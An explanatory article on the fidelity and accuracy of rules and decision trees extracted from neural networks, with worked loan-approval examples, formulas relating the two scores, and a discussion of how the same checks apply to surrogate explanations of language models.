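# Fidelity and accuracy in rule extraction from neural networks, and whether surrogate explanations of language models need the same check

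## What do fidelity and accuracy measure?

Rule extraction methods turn a trained neural network into a short set of readable if-then rules. A neural network computes its answers from a large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. People can read and check a rule, but they can't read a decision off the weights. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and dates the first method to 1988. The scores researchers give to extracted rules include fidelity, which compares the rules with the network, and accuracy, which compares them with the correct answers. Researchers can also make both comparisons when they explain a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, by studying something simpler in its place.

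Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and an analyst finds three rules that imitate it:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If the applicant earns less than 25,000 a year, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose also that a careful review has settled the correct decision for ten applicants. The results look like this:

| Applicants | Correct decision | Network | Rules |
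|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | approve | approve | approve |
| 4 to 7 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 8 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 9 | refuse | approve | approve |
| 10 | approve | refuse | refuse |

The rules agree with the network on nine applicants out of ten, all except applicant 8, so their fidelity is 90%. They give the correct decision for only seven, so their accuracy is 70%. The network gives the correct decision for eight of the ten. The rules repeat both of its mistakes and also get applicant 8 wrong.

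In rule extraction, the network is the *target model*, the trained model that someone wants to explain. The rule set is the *surrogate*, a simpler model or description that the analyst studies in its place. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which a model or surrogate gives the correct answer. *Fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong.

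Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, puts the two definitions into formulas. Write N(x) for the network's answer to an input x, R(x) for the rules' answer and h(x) for the correct one. Then, over a test set:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

The formulas differ in a single term. Fidelity compares the rules' decisions with the network's, so an analyst can measure it by running both on applicants whose correct decision nobody knows. Measuring accuracy requires the correct decisions but not the network.

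The two scores constrain each other only loosely. Wherever the rules and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. But similar accuracies don't guarantee close agreement. For example, if a network is right on 95% of cases and the rules are right on 94%, fidelity is 99% when they fail on almost the same cases and 89% when they fail on entirely different ones. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a recent rule-extraction system, reports networks with over 95% accuracy and rules with 92.6% to 94%. It infers high fidelity from the rules' accuracy, though similar accuracies don't guarantee it. Rules that repeat a network's mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, so the scores can even move in opposite directions.

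Either fidelity or accuracy can be the higher score. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree (a branching series of tests) from its answers. On heart-disease records, the trees were right 81.8% of the time and agreed with their networks 94.1% of the time. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% and 85.7%.

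When the output is a number rather than a category, exact matches are rare, so researchers use a graded measure such as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where the network had 0.87. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than an equally simple model.

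A fidelity score measures agreement only on the inputs used to compute it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases, which is what TREPAN offers, from exact equivalence on every possible input. Exact surrogates exist for some models. For example, one algorithm converts an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree with identical outputs. But even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

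### The four criteria for extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed judging extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou described this framework in 2004 as still the prevailing one, and Bewley (2020) counts it among the most influential of its period.

Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike. Training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights, so two sessions on the same data can produce different networks and then different rules. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) measures consistency as the share of test inputs on which the surrogates from all the sessions give the same answer.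 If the bank trained its network five times and the five resulting rule sets all agreed on eight of the ten applicants, consistency would be 80%.

Comprehensibility is harder to measure, so researchers mostly measure size instead. Zhou counts the rules and the conditions in each rule. Craven and Shavlik admit that a tree's comprehensibility is problematic to measure, and count its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests. Their heart-disease trees averaged 11.8 nodes and 20.8 symbols. Schaaf and colleagues use the average number of tests a tree applies to a case before reaching a decision. None of these counts measures whether a reader understands the rules or the tree, and a short rule about an obscure variable may well be more puzzling than a long one about income.

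El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. The bank's third rule covers everyone the other two miss, so the three rules together cover every input. Of these measures, only fidelity compares the rules with the network they came from.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes it, the model maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and the next token is either sampled from that distribution or is the most probable entry. To produce longer text, the model adds each new token to the sequence and repeats the step. Accuracy still applies to prompts with a known answer, as the share of those prompts on which the model's chosen token is correct.

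Most language models are transformers, a design built from a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list, which researchers call the *residual stream*. A layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later arrives at "Aunt" again: attention can find the earlier "Aunt", pick up the word that followed it, and bring "Sally" forward as a likely continuation. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second table. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the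 Inside*, write the layer as two additions, where h is the residual stream on entry:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because the parts add to the stream without overwriting it, researchers can separate each part's contribution or replace a part with a substitute. They usually replace MLPs, which are hard to interpret. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

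An *activation* is a number that the model computes while turning an input into an output. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Sawant and Krejčí describe, lets researchers save, modify, remove or replace activations while a model is running. The analyst at the bank compared only final decisions, which doesn't show whether the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target model. This property is called *mechanistic faithfulness*.

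Since a language model's output is a whole distribution, counting matching answers throws away most of it. The research centre DFKI, in its catalogue of metrics for explanations, lists correlation and *KL divergence* among the alternatives. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With P(t) as the probability that the target model gives to token t, and Q(t) as the surrogate's, it is the sum over all tokens:

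KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

The result has no upper limit and is zero when the two distributions are identical, so here a low score means high fidelity. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) puts the original model first and the surrogate second.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only two tokens are possible. The target model gives "Sydney" 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2, while the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is about 0.09 with natural logarithms, but a count of matching answers would record full agreement because both put "Sydney" first. If the model instead gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the surrogate 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence falls below 0.001, but the top answers differ. The divergence and the count can therefore rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Both are measures of fidelity because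 they compare the surrogate with the model, not with the correct answer, "Canberra".

### From the surrogate to the model

Four kinds of surrogate for language models come up repeatedly in the research, and none is a rule set of the old sort:

- A *circuit* is a subset of the model's own components and connections that, on the researchers' account, carries out a particular behaviour.
- A *sparse replacement model* is a copy of the model with more readable parts swapped in, as in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, where a learned substitute called a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs.
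- A *written description* is a passage of ordinary language that states what some part of the model represents or does.
- *Another language model* can stand in when the target is closed to outsiders; *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) asks how well a measurement in an open model predicts the corresponding one in the target.

In each case researchers examine one thing and often want to draw a conclusion about another. The analyst at the bank does this too when reading the first rule and reporting that the network refuses people who have missed a payment. The rules' 70% accuracy is very weak support for that report, because rules with the same accuracy could disagree with the network on as many as five of the ten applicants. The 90% fidelity is better support, at least as far as the decisions go. Schaaf and colleagues state that the higher the fidelity, the more reliable the conclusions people draw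 from the surrogate.

Whether that principle is enough for language models is less settled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement, and holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. "Faithful" could mean matching the model's answers, its probabilities or its internal steps, and a surrogate may do well on one of these and badly on another. So which score must be high before a finding about the surrogate can be reported as a finding about the model?

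## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

Rule extraction methods differ mainly in how much they use the network's internal structure. *Decompositional* methods use the weights to derive a rule for each unit, then combine the rules. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on a set of inputs and search for rules that reproduce its outputs. *Eclectic* methods also examine the units, but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. One eclectic method, DEDEC, uses the weights to rank the inputs and choose which ones to include in the rules.

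Researchers don't always apply these labels the same way. Validity Interval Analysis tests a proposed rule by working out the range of activations the rule allows in each part of the network. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, classify it as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic.

### Reading rules off the weights

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. In the simplest kind, a threshold unit, the output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a threshold unit with five yes-or-no inputs. Craven's inputs have no particular meaning, but suppose they describe a loan applicant and an output of 1 means "approve":

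| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| x₁: has a steady job | 6 |
| x₂: has savings | 4 |
| x₃: has a guarantor | 4 |
| x₄: applied online | 0 |
| x₅: missed a payment in the past year | −4 |

The bias is −9. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the unit approves when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

The unit never approves an applicant without a job, since savings and a guarantor bring the total only to −1. For an applicant with a job, savings, a guarantor and a clean payment record are each worth 4 points. The total is −7 with none of these, −3 with one, 1 with two and 5 with all three. So the unit approves exactly the applicants who have a job and at least two of the other advantages.

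Stating this with plain "and" rules takes three of them: job, savings and guarantor; job, savings and no missed payment; job, guarantor and no missed payment. An *m-of-n* rule, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold, needs only one line:

approve if x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}

This rule gives the same answer as the unit for all 32 possible applicants, so its fidelity is 100%.

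A program can find such rules by trying single conditions, then pairs, then longer combinations, and keeping each combination that guarantees the unit's output whatever the other inputs are. With n inputs there are 3ⁿ combinations, because a rule can require an input, require its absence or leave it out. The sign of each weight eliminates one of these options, which reduces the total to 2ⁿ. For example, a missed payment can only lower the unit's total, so no rule for approval needs to require one. That leaves 32 combinations for five inputs but more than a billion for 30. Towell and Shavlik (1993) observe in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that every implementation therefore takes shortcuts.

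The MofN method looks directly for m-of-n rules, which hold when at least m of n conditions are true. It groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It then deletes any group that can't change the unit's output, retrains the biases and writes out what remains as a rule. In one example, a unit has four links with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, and two large links add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between those sums, so the small links never affect the output and the rule is "at least two of the three inputs with large weights".

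Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with a search for plain "and" rules on the task of recognising promoters in DNA. The search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which agreed with the networks on 87% of the training examples. MofN's rules agreed on 99%, and there were fewer than 14 of them before a final step that can split some. These networks were a favourable case because Towell and Shavlik had set the starting weights from biologists' rules, so the weights already tended to fall into groups and each hidden unit had a known meaning.

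For a network with a hidden layer, a decompositional method extracts rules for the hidden units and for the output unit, then substitutes the hidden-unit rules into the output rules. Suppose the output is on whenever hidden unit A or hidden unit B is on, that A is on when x₁ and x₂ hold, and that B is on when x₅ holds. Substitution gives two rules: the output is on if x₁ and x₂ hold, and the output is on if x₅ holds. The method usually must assume that every hidden unit is either fully on or fully off, but Craven points out that trained units often take values in between. Networks also tend to spread a concept over many units, which makes rules about single units hard to understand even if they are correct.

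### Querying the network: TREPAN

TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, avoids these assumptions because it does not use the network's weights. It first runs every training example through the network and uses the network's output as the label. Craven writes that "we treat the network's classifications as ground truth," so if the bank's network approved someone it should have refused, the label is still "approve".

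The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every input the same answer. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf and replaces it with a test, whose outcomes lead to new leaves. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that reach leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. So f(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that reach n and on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf, where the tree and the network agree on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, where they agree on 60%. Then f(n) is 0.02 for the first leaf and 0.04 for the second, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

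Next, TREPAN needs data to choose a test. Ordinary decision-tree algorithms have only the training examples that reach the leaf, which may be very few deep in a tree. TREPAN can also generate inputs and use the network, which Craven and Shavlik call an *oracle*, to label them. They required at least 1,000 inputs, real or generated, for each test. The heart-disease data contained only 303 patients, so even the test at the top of the tree relied mostly on generated inputs.

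Each input TREPAN invents must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. If the leaf holds applicants who missed a payment and earn less than 25,000, every invented applicant must fit that description. TREPAN draws the remaining values at random, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. Craven preferred this to sampling all possible inputs evenly, because a small tree can't match a complicated network everywhere and should match it best where real cases are likely.

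Drawing each value separately can produce odd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies of values from the training examples in a branch, if the frequencies there differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

To choose the test, TREPAN measures how much each candidate reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If a share p of the inputs at a leaf get "approve", the uncertainty in bits is

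−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 bit when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. Suppose a test divides 1,000 evenly split applicants into two groups of 500, one with 80% approvals and the other with 20%. Uncertainty within each group is 0.72 bits, so the test reduces uncertainty by 0.28 bits.

TREPAN then builds an m-of-n test from the best single-condition test. It tries adding a condition with m unchanged, which turns 2-of-{a, b} into 2-of-{a, b, c}, and with m raised by one, which turns 2-of-{a, b} into 3-of-{a, b, c}. It keeps changes that increase the gain. It doesn't use the same input feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, because generating an example that satisfies both tests could be a very hard logic problem.

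A leaf stays a leaf once TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same answer from the network. Craven and Shavlik set the margin, ε, at 5% and accepted a 5% risk of error. The thesis gives the number of inputs needed, all with the same answer, as

m = z²(1 − ε) / ε

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk, so about 52 inputs are enough. Growth also stops when the tree reaches 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree with four levels of tests. Finally, TREPAN merges any branches whose leaves all give the same answer, which shortens the tree without changing its output.

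TREPAN grows a decision tree using the network's answers rather than the correct ones. It expands the leaf that disagrees most with the network, picks the tests that best separate the network's answers, and stops where those answers are uniform. The procedure therefore optimises fidelity, and accuracy is measured only once the tree is finished.

Because it needs nothing but answers, TREPAN works on any classifier. But a tree with 15 tests can match a complicated network only approximately.

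### Exact rules and their length

The algorithm in *NN2Rules* produces rules that match the network on every input. It is decompositional, but it does not assume that units are fully on or off. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, such a network computes a single linear formula. NN2Rules divides the possible inputs into groups in which the same units are active and works out the answer for each group.

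Lal and Mithal illustrate rule extraction with a tiny network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). For a red tomato that is medium or big, its two hidden units both output 1, and the final total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means "ripe". For every other tomato, both units output 0 and the total is −1. Two rules therefore describe the network completely: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big, and otherwise it is unripe.

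The rules have 100% fidelity by construction, so it doesn't need to be estimated from a test set, and their accuracy is the same as the network's. This guarantee applies to networks with categorical inputs. Lal and Mithal sorted numerical inputs, such as age, into three bins before training.

The price is length. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three, on four public datasets. Adult Income asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Contraception whether a woman uses it, Nursery whether a school admits a child, and Cars whether a car is acceptable. Since thousands of rules are no easier to read than a network, they also tried a shortened list with only those rules that apply to at least one training example. The last two columns give the shortened list's fidelity on all test cases and on those the network gets wrong:

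| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, shortened list | Fidelity, all test cases | Fidelity, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full rule list for Adult Income is about seven times as long as a list of every distinct high earner in the training data, which would have 1,793 entries. Part of the excess arises because the algorithm's rules have to introduce the inputs in a fixed order, which splits some general rules into many narrow ones. A shorter exact list may therefore well exist.

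Shortening works very well on Adult Income, where the list loses 96% of its rules and less than 1% of its fidelity. On Nursery, overall fidelity also falls only slightly, but removing 38 of the 280 rules leaves the list unable to reproduce almost half of the network's mistakes. The last column shows this as *agreement on errors*, the share of the network's wrong answers on which the surrogate gives the same wrong answer. These mismatches have little effect on overall fidelity because the network is wrong on only 1.2% of the test cases, yet those cases account for more than a third of all the disagreements between the shortened list and the network.

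Lal and Mithal offer a plausible reason. Networks often go wrong on kinds of input that were rare or missing in training, and a method that relies on the training data has few or no examples of these to work from. The shortened list leaves out rules that cover no training example. Towell and Shavlik had seen a similar gap in 1993, even on training examples. In finding splice junctions in DNA, their MofN rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when the network was right and 31% when it was wrong.

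Lal and Mithal conclude that their lists "can be safely pruned". That seems fair for summarising the network's usual behaviour, but the results on Nursery and Cars are poor for finding out why it makes mistakes, which is one of their intended uses. On Nursery's errors, the shortened list did worse than a black-box tree, a simplified TREPAN without invented inputs, which agreed with the network on 87.5% of them. On Cars, the same kind of tree agreed with the network on only 38.5% of errors, so neither approach is reliably better on errors once the list is short.

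### What size of network can recent methods handle?

Most of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues identified were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Recent work on whole networks has stayed near that size. *xDNN(ASP)*, a decompositional method from January 2026, works backwards from the output. It finds rules that predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer, then rules that predict each condition in those rules from the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. The experiments used artificial data with ten inputs, and most of the networks had one hidden layer of up to 128 units.

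The number of rules grows in proportion to the size of the network, so a large network's rules are hard to inspect by eye. Fidelity was lower on the harder of the two tasks, where the best rules were right 83.4% of the time and their network was right 91.9% of the time, so the rules and the network disagreed on at least 8.5% of cases.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) apply the pedagogical approach to networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on data about breast cancer, heart failure and diabetes. Their program starts with a population of rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them, and keeps the best over many generations. They call the main objective accuracy, but their formula measures fidelity. An optional second objective rewards fewer conditions. When both objectives are used, the program returns a range of rule sets, each of which could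 agree more closely with the network only by adding conditions. The user then chooses how much fidelity to give up for brevity.

Another response is to train networks whose rules can be read without approximation. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks that can be read directly as logical formulas if their units meet certain conditions. It presents this as a way to avoid the "irreducible fidelity gap" of extracting rules after training. That gap is not always irreducible, since NN2Rules extracts rules after training without one, but Lal and Mithal tested it only on networks with nine hidden units.

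None of these methods comes close to turning a language model into a list of rules. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, attempted something narrower with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They first expressed the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, in terms of *features*. Features are units of a learned sparse dictionary. Each is active on few inputs, and people can often interpret it as a concept. They then wrote rules for when a given feature becomes active. Under a typical rule, a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by the word "speaks", promotes "English". Other rules suppress a feature. For example, "Montreal" in place of another city counts against "English".

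About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well. Friedman and colleagues checked this by using the rules to predict whether a feature was active. For each feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all, then used some of these texts to choose the rules and the rest to score them. This left out weak activations, which are presumably harder to predict. The rules also fit worse in higher layers, where their conditions are other features instead of words, and those features need descriptions of their own.

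## Why can rules become more accurate by matching the network less?

Rules that correct a network's mistakes gain accuracy but match the network less. The bank's three rules copy the network's mistakes on applicants 9 and 10, and also get applicant 8 wrong. Suppose the analyst adds exceptions to the rules, one after another:

| Rules | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Original three rules | 70% | 90% |
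| Also refuse applicant 9 | 80% | 80% |
| Also approve applicant 10 | 90% | 70% |
| Also approve applicant 8 | 100% | 80% |

The first two exceptions correct the network's mistakes, so each raises accuracy by ten points and lowers fidelity by ten points. The third raises both scores because the network classified applicant 8 correctly. Accuracy and fidelity conflict only on inputs that the network gets wrong, because on all other inputs the network's answer is the correct one.

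The conflict between fidelity and accuracy therefore grows with the network's error rate. If a network is right on 99% of inputs, perfectly faithful rules are also right on 99%, and perfectly accurate rules agree with the network on 99%. Rules can score high on both measures, but they can reach 100% on both only if the network makes no mistakes.

Zhou named this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma in 2004. In 2003, Zhou and colleagues had published an algorithm that produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and high accuracy and moderate fidelity in another. The usual criteria for extracted rules included both scores, so they gave no way to choose between the two configurations.

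Zhou cites six papers, including Towell and Shavlik's, in which extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than the networks they came from. Zhou suggests that an extraction algorithm may implicitly detect a network's errors, and leaves the deeper cause to future work. One plausible explanation is that a short set of rules can't reproduce every irregularity in a network's answers, and some irregularities are mistakes. If the bank's network refuses one well-paid applicant with a clean record because of a quirk in its training data, the three rules will still approve that applicant, as they approve all similar applicants.

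### Replacing the network or explaining it

In Zhou's view, the dilemma arises because researchers have confused two goals, which Zhou calls rule extraction *using* neural networks and rule extraction *for* neural networks.

In extraction using networks, the bank wants readable rules that make good decisions, and it can discard the network once it has helped produce them. Zhou therefore drops fidelity from the four criteria and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In extraction for networks, the bank keeps the network and wants to understand how it decides, so Zhou drops accuracy instead.

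If the goal is to replace the network, the extracted rules have to improve on rules learned directly from the data, since otherwise there is no reason to train a network first. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those of two ordinary decision-tree algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3. TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant.

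Later results are more mixed. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which finds rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer, then rewrites their conditions in terms of the inputs. On three of six tasks, ECLAIRE's rules were more accurate than those of C5.0, a successor to C4.5, which was trained on the data alone. The largest gain was on an artificial task called XOR, which has ten random inputs, of which only the first two affect the answer. ECLAIRE's rules were right 91.8% of the time on this task, while C5.0's were right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On recognising letters of the alphabet, ECLAIRE reached 55.7% against C5.0's 63.1%, though a variant that also used the raw inputs reached 64.9%.

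When the goal is to explain the network, Zhou considers rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable because they can't show how it works. Bewley agrees in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, calling such rules "an actively bad result" because they may hide the network's limitations.

In one experiment from a paper first titled *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Within that range, the formula's typical error was 38% larger than the network's. For the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, it was 9% smaller. The formula's fidelity was nearly the same in both cases, with an R² of about 0.65. Someone who studied only the formula would therefore underestimate the network's error on high-income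 homes, and couldn't detect this from the fidelity score.

Bewley also argues that compromising between the two goals makes no sense, and extends the argument to *agents*, programs that choose a series of actions. In earlier work, Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate programs that drove a simulated car. The largest trees chose the same action more than 99.9% of the time on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A medium-sized tree is therefore the better choice for driving safely, but someone who wants to know how the original program drives has reason to prefer a large one.

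### What accuracy and fidelity show together

If a task has only two possible answers, the network's accuracy *a*, the rules' accuracy *r* and the fidelity *f* determine how often the rules repeat the network's mistakes.

Every test input falls into one of four groups:

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | p | q |
| **Network wrong** | s | w |

The letters stand for shares of the test set, so they add up to 1. The network's accuracy is a = p + q, and the rules' accuracy is r = p + s. With only two possible answers, the rules and the network agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so fidelity is f = p + w.

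Adding the two accuracies gives a + r = 2p + q + s. Since p + q + s = 1 − w, this is the same as a + r = p + 1 − w, so p = a + r − 1 + w. Substituting this into f = p + w gives f = a + r − 1 + 2w, and therefore

w = (1 − a − r + f) / 2

For the bank's original rules, w = (1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.2, or two applicants in ten (applicants 9 and 10). Agreement on errors is w divided by the network's error rate, 1 − a, which here is 0.2 / 0.2, or 100%.

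Since none of the four shares can be negative, the rules' accuracy must lie within a range set by the other two scores:

|a + f − 1| ≤ r ≤ 1 − |a − f|

For example, if the network's accuracy and the fidelity are both 90%, the rules' accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. At 80%, the rules repeat all of the network's mistakes and add as many of their own, while at 100% they repeat none. Both rule sets have the same fidelity, but only the less accurate one is useful for studying the network's mistakes. If *a* and *f* stay the same, each extra point of accuracy for the rules lowers the share of cases that both get wrong by half a point, which supports Zhou's objection to rules that are too accurate.

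When a paper reports only accuracies, the same algebra shows that fidelity must lie between |a + r − 1| and 1 − |a − r|. For example, *xDNN(ASP)* reports accuracies of 96.3% for the network and 94% for the rules in its best configuration on the XOR task, so fidelity could be anything from 90.3% to 97.7%.

If a task has more than two possible answers, the rules and the network can give different wrong answers on the same input. The formula for w then gives only an upper limit on the share of inputs where they give the same wrong answer.

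### How often did TREPAN's trees repeat the network's mistakes?

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, and each is a question with two answers: whether a patient has heart disease, whether a stretch of DNA contains a promoter, whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein, and which party a member of the US House of Representatives belongs to, judging by their votes. They reported the first three scores below. The last three columns come from applying the formula to their rounded averages and dataset sizes:

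| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement when network is right | Agreement on errors | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 95% | 90% | 47 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 90% | 40% | 44 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 95% | 58% | 1,180 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97% | 83% | 34 |

The trees agreed with the networks at least 90% of the time on every task when the networks were right, but agreement ranged from 40% to 90% when the networks were wrong. Fidelity scores for heart disease and protein coding differ by less than two points, but the trees repeated nine in ten of the network's mistakes on heart disease and fewer than six in ten on protein coding.

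On promoters, the trees were right more often than they agreed with the network, even though they were less accurate than the network. They corrected about 26 of the network's roughly 44 mistakes and repeated the other 18 or so. But they also made about 40 mistakes on sequences that the network had classified correctly, and these account for most of the disagreement.

These estimates are rough, mainly because three of the four datasets are small. Rounding in the published scores can change agreement on errors by only about one percentage point, but the promoter figure is based on just 44 errors, so chance could easily move it by 15 points in either direction. The protein-coding figure is much more reliable because it is based on more than a thousand errors. The errors also come from several networks, because Craven and Shavlik used cross-validation. They split the data into parts (ten for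 most tasks, four for protein coding) and tested each network on the part left out of its training. Even so, the difference between heart disease and promoters is too large to be due to chance.

### How much agreement would there be without extraction?

Two accurate models agree often even if neither has learned anything from the other, because both usually give the correct answer. Suppose that whether the rules make a mistake has nothing to do with whether the network does. On a task with two answers, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

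e = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If two models are each right 90% of the time on a two-class task, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of inputs. At 95% accuracy they agree on 90.5%, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes in a study of how vision models and people group parts of an image. It concludes that raw agreement "mostly restates accuracy". Rules can therefore reach 90% fidelity to a network just because both are 95% accurate, even if their errors are unrelated.

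Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and social scientists use to compare raters. In a task with two answers, it is

κ = (f − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 0 if the rules and the network agree only as often as their accuracies would predict, and 1 if they always agree. For TREPAN's trees and for ECLAIRE's rules on the XOR task, where the network was right 96.6% of the time, the formulas give:

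| Task | Agreement expected from independent errors | Actual fidelity | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.9% | 94.1% | 0.79 |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 0.27 |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 0.44 |
| Voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 0.74 |
| XOR (ECLAIRE) | 89.0% | 91.4% | 0.22 |

ECLAIRE's fidelity on XOR is higher than TREPAN's on promoters, but it is only 2.4 points above what we would expect if the rules and the network made errors independently. ECLAIRE's rules repeated about 44% of the network's mistakes, or roughly 15 out of 34.

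*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different and is undefined when both models are perfect. For the XOR accuracies, the highest possible kappa is about 0.57, so 0.22 is less poor than it looks.

Independent errors are also a low baseline for agreement. Some inputs are hard for almost any model, so models trained separately on the same data often fail on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with human volunteers. In all three of their experiments with altered images, the networks' mistakes overlapped even more than people's did, although none of the networks had learned to imitate another. Some of a surrogate's agreement with its target model may likewise come from shared data and from inputs that are hard for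 both.

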